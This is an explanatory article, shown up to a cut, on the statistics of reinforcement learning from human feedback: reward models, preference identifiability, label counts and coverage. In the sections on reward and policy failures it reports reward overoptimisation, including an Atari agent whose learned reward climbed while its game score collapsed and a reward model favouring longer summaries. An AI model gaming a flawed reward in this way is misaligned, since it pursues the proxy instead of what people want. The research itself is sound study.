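# Inferring human preferences from limited data and optimising a model against the result

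## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to behave as people want when nobody can write down exactly what they want. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any output, even one no person has judged. They then adjust the original model until its outputs score well.

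OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and the developers of other leading language models adopted the method. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as one of three main kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on web text. The others are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on checkable problems uses a growing share of the computing, but it helps little with qualities a program can't easily check, such as whether a summary is clear or a reply tactful.

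The statistical problem in RLHF is to estimate what people prefer from a limited number of noisy choices. The optimisation problem is to change the model until that estimate rates its behaviour highly. The optimiser has no access to the preferences themselves, so it works from the estimate, including its mistakes.

### One prompt and three summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a short Reddit post that makes a convenient example. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. The model has to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

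A language model trained only on web text is poor at this, because it has learned to continue text and might add more of the post. The first stage is therefore supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers that people have written. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became the standard one. Its supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. The fine-tuned model is already a usable policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It also becomes the reference policy, the fixed starting point that later training usually keeps the model close to.

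Suppose the beach post has three candidate summaries. Summary A mentions the poster's date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Summary B, which the poster wrote himself, says he is terrified and going on a first date after three years in a relationship. Summary C says that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling to the beach, and that he is nervous and excited and wants tips. To make a comparison, a labeller reads the post and two of the summaries, then picks one. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for 33,000 prompts with about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

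Developers would find it hard to write down rules for good summaries instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often let the robot score well without making anything a person would call scrambled egg.

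Demonstrations avoid that difficulty but have others. Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, whereas a person would struggle to control the robot through a single backflip. Even where people can demonstrate a task, Stiennon and colleagues point out that training a model to match human text penalises an invented fact no more heavily than a harmless choice of synonym, and that the model copies bad demonstrations along with good ones. The deeper reason for using comparisons is the assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues state this assumption openly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), and note that it fails for bare yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer is as hard as answering.

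People could also give each response a mark out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also removed human inconsistency in a separate test by having a program supply exact scores or exact comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people find them easier to make.

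### Fitting the reward model

Optimisation needs a number for each response, and the labellers have supplied only choices. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ be the gap in reward between two responses. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, written $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, is then

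$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

The formula converts how often people prefer one summary to another into a difference in reward. If 73 people in 100 prefer summary C to summary B, the best-fitting gap is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. If 73 in 100 also prefer B to A, and 88 in 100 prefer C to A, then rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C fit all three results almost exactly. People sometimes pick the worse summary, but they do so less often as the gap widens, so the rate of these mistakes helps to estimate the gap.

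Real datasets do not put each pair to a hundred people. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons spread over a great many posts, so the reward has to be a function that carries over from one post to the next. In practice it is a language model, usually the supervised one, with its last layer replaced by a single numerical output. Given $n$ comparisons, in which $y_{w,i}$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_{l,i}$ the one they rejected, training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable:

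$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that if one holds the network's internal features fixed and trains only the last layer, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses. Their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shares its title with Lambert's book.

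The learned reward $\hat r$ stands in for the true reward, an unobserved function that measures how good a response is by the standard the training is supposed to serve. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with each other, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are for responses roughly like those the labellers had been judging, and optimisation can lead a policy to produce very different ones.

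### Training the policy against the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The policy needs no further training, but each answer takes $n$ times as much computation to produce.

The alternative is to change the policy itself, so that a single draw is likely to be good. The standard objective is

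$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average learned reward of responses from the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is zero when the two policies agree. The weight $\beta$ is the increase in average reward needed to offset each additional nat of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single answer and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

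This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward $\hat r$ over $\beta$, divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short proof. Solving the formula for $\hat r$ and substituting it into the objective leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each prompt. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The result is older than its use on chatbots.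 *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits it to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023), while *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) cites Korbak and colleagues (2022).

Suppose, unrealistically, that A, B and C are the only possible summaries of the beach post, and that the reference policy produces them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With the rewards worked out earlier, the probabilities change as follows.

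| Summary | Learned reward | Reference policy | Exact solution, β = 1 | Exact solution, β = 0.5 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 18% | 4% | 6% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 29% | 16% | 35% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 53% | 80% | 59% |

A smaller $\beta$ favours the top-scoring summary more strongly. A one-unit difference in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

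The calculation is quick with only three possible summaries but infeasible in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{225}$ texts of 48 tokens. Developers therefore use a reinforcement learning algorithm to move towards the solution step by step. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

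In outline, PPO repeats a short cycle. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, and the algorithm compares each response's result with that estimate. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, with a cap that removes any benefit from changing a probability too far in one update. People take no part in this stage, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. It does take a lot of computing, and Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser.

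This approach worked well enough to become standard in the field. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Later methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) drop the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Fitting a reward to human feedback and then optimising it was an existing idea when Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017. They mainly wanted to reduce the human feedback required, because a reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge. Their system used a learned reward to evaluate the agent's behaviour and needed human feedback on less than 1% of it. A year later, Leike and colleagues made it a principle that a system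 should learn its objective separately from the behaviour that meets it. They argued that a separate reward lets developers examine an agent's objective apart from its behaviour and switch to a stronger optimiser when one becomes available.

Inferring preferences and optimising a model against them have different purposes, but the two steps need not run one after the other. Christiano and colleagues ran them side by side, collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat the two steps, although most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and few from the policies trained by PPO.

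The steps also have different standards of success. Fitting the reward succeeds if the learned reward recovers the true one, which reflects what people prefer, while training the policy succeeds if the resulting behaviour is good. The two often succeed or fail together. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example of overoptimisation, a failure that starts with a mistaken reward. In this Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), a new agent trained against a frozen reward model, and its learned reward climbed while its actual game score collapsed.

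In the racing game Enduro, one of those Christiano and colleagues tried, an agent trained on a reward fitted to human choices finished with a higher score than one trained on the game's real score, even though the real score was exactly the right reward. The player has to pass other cars, and an agent pressing buttons at random hardly ever does, so a standard algorithm given the real score had almost nothing to learn from and learned poorly. Human labellers tended to favour clips in which the agent was making any progress towards passing, so the reward fitted to their choices could credit the agent before it passed a car. This explanation is plausible, but the human-feedback result comes from a single run.

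Language models provide milder examples of both cases. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training against that flawed reward still produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after the researchers had controlled for length. For the other case, suppose the best possible summary of the beach post has one chance in a million under the reference policy. A perfect reward model would give it the highest score, but PPO learns only from responses the policy writes. The chance of that summary appearing at least once in ten thousand attempts is about 1%.

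A bad answer from a trained model may come from a fault in the reward model or in the training of the policy, and the reward scores help to show which. If the bad answer scores higher than a better one, the reward model does not reflect what people want, and a stronger optimiser will probably make the answers worse. If the bad answer scores lower but the policy still gives it, the reward model has ranked the answers correctly and the fault is in the training of the policy, so more comparisons of the same kind would help little.

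## What comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model can be wrong even if people's choices between responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Some features of the true reward have no effect on anyone's choices, so collecting more choices will never reveal them. Other features do affect choices, but developers can't estimate the effect well because they have too few choices, or choices between the wrong responses. Statisticians call a reward identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out.

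### Unlimited comparisons

Comparisons fix only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Take any reward function and add a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The difference between two responses stays the same:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and that number can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 5 to every reward is the simplest case. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the original and shifted reward functions have equal likelihood on any dataset. The shift that Ouyang and colleagues applied to their scores set only one constant for the whole model.

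This freedom does no harm in training a policy. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels on division by $Z(x)$. But it could mislead a developer who used the same scores to find prompts that the model answers badly. A score of 3 for a beach summary and 1 for some tax advice is no evidence that the summary is better, because no labeller compared the two. A labeller can also prefer one of two terrible answers as strongly as one of two excellent ones.

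Even within a prompt, comparisons determine the reward gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons links them. If people compare A with B and D with E, but never compare across the two pairs, the reward gap between the pairs could be anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes comparisons as identifying reward differences only on the "covered comparison support". A neural network will still output a number for the missing gap, based on patterns from other prompts.

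The size of a unit of reward also comes from an assumption. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise in people's choices, so a reward gap of 1 always means log-odds of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each response has an average reward and a spread around it, and proves that comparisons alone can't identify the two. It proposes also asking people whether a single response meets each of two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", which makes both the average and the spread identifiable.

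### When ambiguity matters

Which of these ambiguities are harmless depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test. It treats a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the data the source would produce in unlimited quantity. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the data can't distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$, so the two belong to the same group. A learning algorithm can at best find the group that contains the true reward.

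They then treat the intended use as a second function, $g$, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants from it, such as a policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity if every reward in a group gives the same output:

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Comparisons of responses to the same prompt can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by some $c(x)$, a term that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response. These reward functions all give the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, so the ambiguity doesn't affect that policy. However, the comparisons can't determine which prompts have a best answer that scores below zero, because adding $c(x)$ can change the sign of that score. Anything computed from the comparisons leaves the reward function at least as ambiguous, so later processing can't recover the missing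 information.

Skalse and colleagues apply the test to tasks with many steps, like the robot and Atari tasks of Christiano and colleagues. An agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, arrives in state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. People compare two trajectories, and the log-odds that they choose the first over the second are proportional to the first's return minus the second's.

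If people compare fragments of every length, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They also determine the zero point, because one of the fragments is empty and has a return of zero.

Comparing only whole trajectories leaves more open. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

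This is called potential shaping, and it moves reward earlier or later in the trajectory. In the discounted sum, every $\Phi$ term cancels except the one for the starting state $s_0$, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift equally and no comparison changes. Similarly, comparing whole answers from a language model does not determine which words in an answer produced the reward. But potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find an optimal policy.

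### What mistakes reveal

We can learn more about a reward from noisy choices than from perfect ones, provided the noise has the assumed form. If everyone always picked the better summary of the beach post, C would always beat B, and B would always beat A. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C would fit those results, but so would 0, 1.9 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people would prefer C to B 73% of the time with the first set of rewards and 52% of the time with the second.

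Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons of fragments never distinguish a reward function from the same function multiplied by a positive constant. In some environments, these comparisons also can't distinguish it from any distorted version that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero. Noisy comparisons of the same fragments remove all of this ambiguity, because the rate of mistakes depends on the difference in reward between the two fragments.

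The order of the rewards is enough to identify the single best response, but the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective also depends on the gaps between them. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy from the earlier example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C give a policy that produces C 53% of the time and B 29%. Rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 give one that produces B 50% of the time and C 37%. Gaps also matter when actions have uncertain results, since an agent can't decide whether a gamble is worth taking if it only knows which outcomes are better. For most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study, the ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment, but noiseless comparisons are a notable exception.

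They also warn that the extra information depends heavily on the form of the noise. If people's mistakes follow a different pattern from the one assumed, the fitted gaps will be wrong. Asking about gambles is one way to measure gaps without relying on mistakes. A person who is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C values B halfway between A and C. Choices between gambles determine returns up to a scale and a constant, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. This result assumes that people judge gambles by their expected value to them, which is also a strong assumption.

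### A reward used in a changed environment

An ambiguity in the reward can be harmless in the environment where the developer learned it and harmful in another. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens half the time. The true reward is 10 if it opens and 0 if it stays shut, so a push is worth 5 on average. A reward of −100 if it opens and 110 if it stays shut also averages 5. Someone who learns the reward from a skilled robot's choices can't distinguish the two, because those choices depend only on the average. But if the hinges are oiled and the door now opens nine times in ten, a push is worth 9 on average under the true reward and −79 under the other.

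Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Let $\tau_1$ be the transition probabilities in training and $\tau_2$ those in deployment, and let $L(s,a)$ be any set of numbers at all. For any true reward $R_1$ there is another reward $R_2$ with the same average as $R_1$ for every action under $\tau_1$, and with

$$\sum_{s'}\tau_2(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')=L(s,a)$$

for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. The left-hand side is the action's average reward in deployment.

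In the door example, this means solving two equations for two unknown rewards, which is possible whenever the two probabilities of opening differ, even slightly. If the data reveal only averages, the learned reward could assign any value to an action whose results have changed.

The theorem covers any data that one could compute from the expected values of actions, which includes demonstrations. It applies only when the reward depends on the result of an action and not just on the action itself. It is less of a problem for comparisons, because people who compare recorded trajectories can see whether the door opened, so their choices do separate the two rewards. Comparisons still leave the reward completely undetermined for events that could not happen in training but can happen in deployment.

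Cao and colleagues (2021), whose work Skalse and Abate (2024) cite in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the ambiguity of demonstrations by combining data from several environments. If the robot's teacher also demonstrates with a stiff door and an oiled one, fewer false rewards will fit all the demonstrations.

### Ten comparisons and a hundred

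Real data are finite, so even the identifiable differences come with error. Suppose ten people compare summaries B and C, and seven prefer C. Write $d$ for the reward of C minus the reward of B. The log-likelihood of the result is

$$\ell(d) = 7\log\sigma(d) + 3\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

Its slope is $7-10\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d)=0.7$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore $\hat d=\log(7/3)$, or 0.85.

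The more sharply the likelihood falls on either side of that number, the more we can trust it. The Fisher information measures this sharpness. For $n$ independent comparisons of one pair, it equals $n\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring C, and the standard error is roughly one over its square root. Here the information is $10\times0.7\times0.3=2.1$ and the standard error is 0.69. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

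| Result | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Same interval as a share preferring C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 | −0.5 to 2.2 | 38% to 90% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 60% to 78% |

Ten comparisons are too few to show which of two summaries is better. A hundred are enough for that, but they still leave the size of the gap between them uncertain by a factor of three. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

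Close pairs need especially many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the rule of thumb that detecting a preference 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments, where $\delta$ is the distance of $p$ from one half. A reward gap of 1 takes about 50 judgments and a gap of 0.1 takes about 4,200. Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had win rates within ten percentage points of even, so each of those pairs needed at least 260 votes, and often far more.

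Adding up labels can also overstate the evidence, because the formula assumes the labels are independent. For example, the pairs that Ouyang and colleagues drew from a single ranking all came from one person's judgment of the same few responses. When the team shuffled the pairs as if they were separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the problem.

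### Coverage

No dataset contains a hundred judgments of every pair, so a reward model has to learn from some responses and apply the result to others. Its error on a new response depends on how similar that response is to the ones people compared. With fixed features and a trained last layer, Liu, Shi and Sun give the formula. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of preferring the first, the information about the weights is the matrix

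$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}.$$

The standard error of the predicted gap for a new pair with feature difference $v$ is then approximately $\sqrt{v^{\top}I^{-1}v}$. It is smaller when more earlier pairs differed in the same way as the new one. If none did, the matrix $I$ has no inverse in that direction and the data cannot be used to estimate the gap.

Suppose a reward model has one feature for whether a summary includes the poster's question and another for whether it avoids inventing details. The reference policy rarely invents anything, so of 1,000 comparisons, 990 are between summaries that differ only in whether they include the question, and 10 are between summaries that differ only in whether they invent a detail. In both groups, people prefer the better summary 70% of the time. The standard error is 0.07 for the weight on the question and 0.69 for the weight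 on invention. The second figure is the same as in the example of seven people in ten.

With only ten comparisons, there is about a one in twenty chance that most of the labels favour the invented detail. The reward model would then learn to reward invention. A test on fresh comparisons from the same source would hardly detect this, because accuracy would drop only from 70% to 69.6%. But if training changed the policy so that half of all pairs differed in invention, the reward model's accuracy would be only 50%.

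Coverage is how well the comparison data represent the responses the trained policy will produce. Held-out accuracy, which developers measure on comparisons they kept out of training, is an average over responses like those in the dataset, but training the policy changes which responses appear. This change helps explain why Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons as their Pong agent learned.

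The formula is only a guide for large networks, because they change their features as they train. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives confidence intervals for a learned reward when annotators differ from one another, and finds that estimating those differences widens the intervals. Liu, Shi and Sun consider the broader problem largely open, because developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones, which the usual theory does not account for.

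### Agreement and accuracy

InstructGPT's reward model predicted its labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Although these figures are almost equal, the model could still have had much to learn from the labellers.

Let $m$ be the share of people who pick the more popular response in a pair. A perfect reward model matches a randomly chosen person with probability $m$, while two people agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. If every pair is equally hard, 72.6% agreement implies that a perfect reward model would score 83.6%. *TripScore* (2025) similarly converts 71.7% agreement in judgments of travel plans into a ceiling of 83.9%. Assuming equally hard pairs, InstructGPT's reward model was about 11 percentage points short of its ceiling.

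But some pairs are harder than others. At the other extreme, people would be unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the remaining 55%. They would still agree with one another 72.6% of the time, but a perfect reward model would also score 72.6%, because it can do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. The ceiling could be anywhere between these two values, and the agreement rate alone does not show where.

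Some of the disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry assumption that people are less consistent when two responses are closer in quality.

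Averaging over several people reduces this noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. They also found that dropping the labels that people were less sure of usually made the reward model less accurate, because an uncertain label still contains some information.

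Very high agreement figures often come from selection. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* a score of 0.89 for their 40,000 examples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and removed the pair if even those three were far apart. This made the dataset cleaner, but the score does not measure how often people agree before such filtering.

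More data and larger models have not pushed accuracy close to 100%. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two reward models predicted which answer a person had voted for, leaving out ties. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had trained one of them on more than five million human preferences. The other was a public model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

| Type of prompt | Pairs tested | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
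|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Arena's model predicts people's choices on everyday requests about as accurately as InstructGPT's did in 2022. The figures suggest that a large share of these choices is hard to predict, though they don't measure progress because the people and prompts differ. Choices in mathematics are easier to predict, probably because often only one answer is correct.

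The public model's results also show how much accuracy depends on the source of the comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that three related models agreed with people 71% to 81% of the time on its developers' own held-out data. Arena's votes may be noisier than those labels, but noise can't explain the whole difference, since Arena's model did much better on the same votes. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) also reports that seven reward models scored between 59% and 84% on a standard benchmark, but between 60% and 69% on subjective everyday preferences.

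### Differences that labellers miss

An even split between two responses may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better and most people failed to notice. Suppose summary D is the same as C, except that it wrongly says the couple will drive to the beach. A labeller who checks the post will see the error, but one who skims it will find C and D equally good.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding two quantities to the Bradley–Terry formula:

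$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(b+a\,[\,r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\,]\big).$$

The multiplier $a$ represents attention, and $b$ represents any habit unrelated to quality, such as picking the first response shown. If $b=0$ and $a$ is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model still holds, and the learned rewards are the true rewards multiplied by $a$. If attention differs between pairs, there may be no reward function that fits the choices, which would be a failure of the choice model itself.

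A small gap in reward that people see clearly can produce the same choices as a large gap that they see poorly. People prefer C to D 62% of the time if the true gap is 5 and $a$ is 0.1, but also if the gap is 0.5 and $a$ is 1. Collecting more labels would make the 62% estimate more precise without showing which explanation is right. Xing proves that if $a$ and $b$ can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards can reproduce the observed choices.

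Even when $a$ is known and $b$ is zero, low attention makes labels much less informative. The Fisher information in one label is $a^2p(1-p)$, so a tenth of the attention means about a hundredth of the information near an even split. Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which response is better. If the gap has size $\delta$ and the chance of error must be at most $\varepsilon$, then

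$$n\;\geq\;\frac{4(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{a^2\delta^2}.$$

For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, any method of analysis needs at least 4 labels when $a=1$ and at least 324 when $a=0.1$. When $a=0$, the labels carry no information about the gap, so no number of them is enough.

These mathematical results don't establish how inattentive real labellers are. Xing leaves that to future experiments on how time, information and AI assistance affect people's judgments. Measurements such as response times might also help distinguish an unnoticed difference from a true tie. The practical worry is still plausible, because the errors that are hardest to notice, such as fluent but false claims, are often ones developers most want the reward model to penalise.

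### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing the pairs carefully, which is called active learning. The factor $p(1-p)$ in the information formula is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.01 when they are 99% agreed, so a label on an obvious pair gives about a twenty-fifth as much information as a label on a close one. The two items in a pair should also differ in features that the existing data cover poorly.

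In the example with two features, a developer could ask for 500 comparisons about the question and 500 about invention, instead of 990 and 10. The standard error of the weight on invention would fall from 0.69 to 0.10, while that of the other weight would rise only from 0.07 to 0.10. Liu, Shi and Sun describe D-optimal design, a standard way to automate this choice, which picks the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. Other methods choose the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. Some also choose which annotator to ask, since a reliable annotator's label is more informative than a careless one's.

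Lee studied how to divide a fixed number of judgments among types of prompt to detect which of two models people prefer. The gain from choosing this division depends on how unevenly the information is spread across types. If all types are about equally informative, no scheme does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts. If a few types contain most of the information, it is better to collect a few judgments on every type first and then concentrate on the most informative ones. In most of the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Lee examined, the information was spread fairly evenly.

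Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models using both benchmark questions and reward-model scores, then kept only the 10% of items with the highest Fisher information. In coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge, the ranking from this smaller set had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking. However, they picked those items after fitting their statistical model to all the data. A developer who has to choose items before seeing any answers would probably need to keep more of them.

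Active learning can also go wrong when labellers overlook differences. A rule that selects pairs with even splits will keep choosing C and D, because people divide almost equally between them, even though each label reveals very little. Xing concludes that choosing pairs cleverly can't make up for inattention when the choice of pair doesn't change how closely labellers look. In such cases it is better to help people see the difference. Wang and colleagues, for instance, encouraged their annotators to check facts by searching the web and required them to justify every choice in one or two sentences.

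## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Developers can learn the wrong reward even from plenty of comparisons covering all the right responses, if people don't choose the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. Suppose summary C's true reward is 0.5 higher than summary B's, but B is longer, and labellers favour length as if it added 1 to the reward. They then prefer C with probability $\sigma(0.5-1)$, or 38%, and the fitted gap is about −0.5. More data only narrows the 95% interval around this wrong value. The interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1 with 100 comparisons, and from −0.54 to −0.46 with 10,000.

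This is misspecification: the truth lies outside the possibilities the fitted model allows. Given unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, measured by KL divergence. Sometimes even the closest reward fits badly. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices, and a developer who looks at the fit will notice. The problem is harder to detect in the length example, because a reward that favours length fits those choices perfectly and accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal the error.

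### What a small mistake costs

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Both concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what a person does instead of from comparisons.

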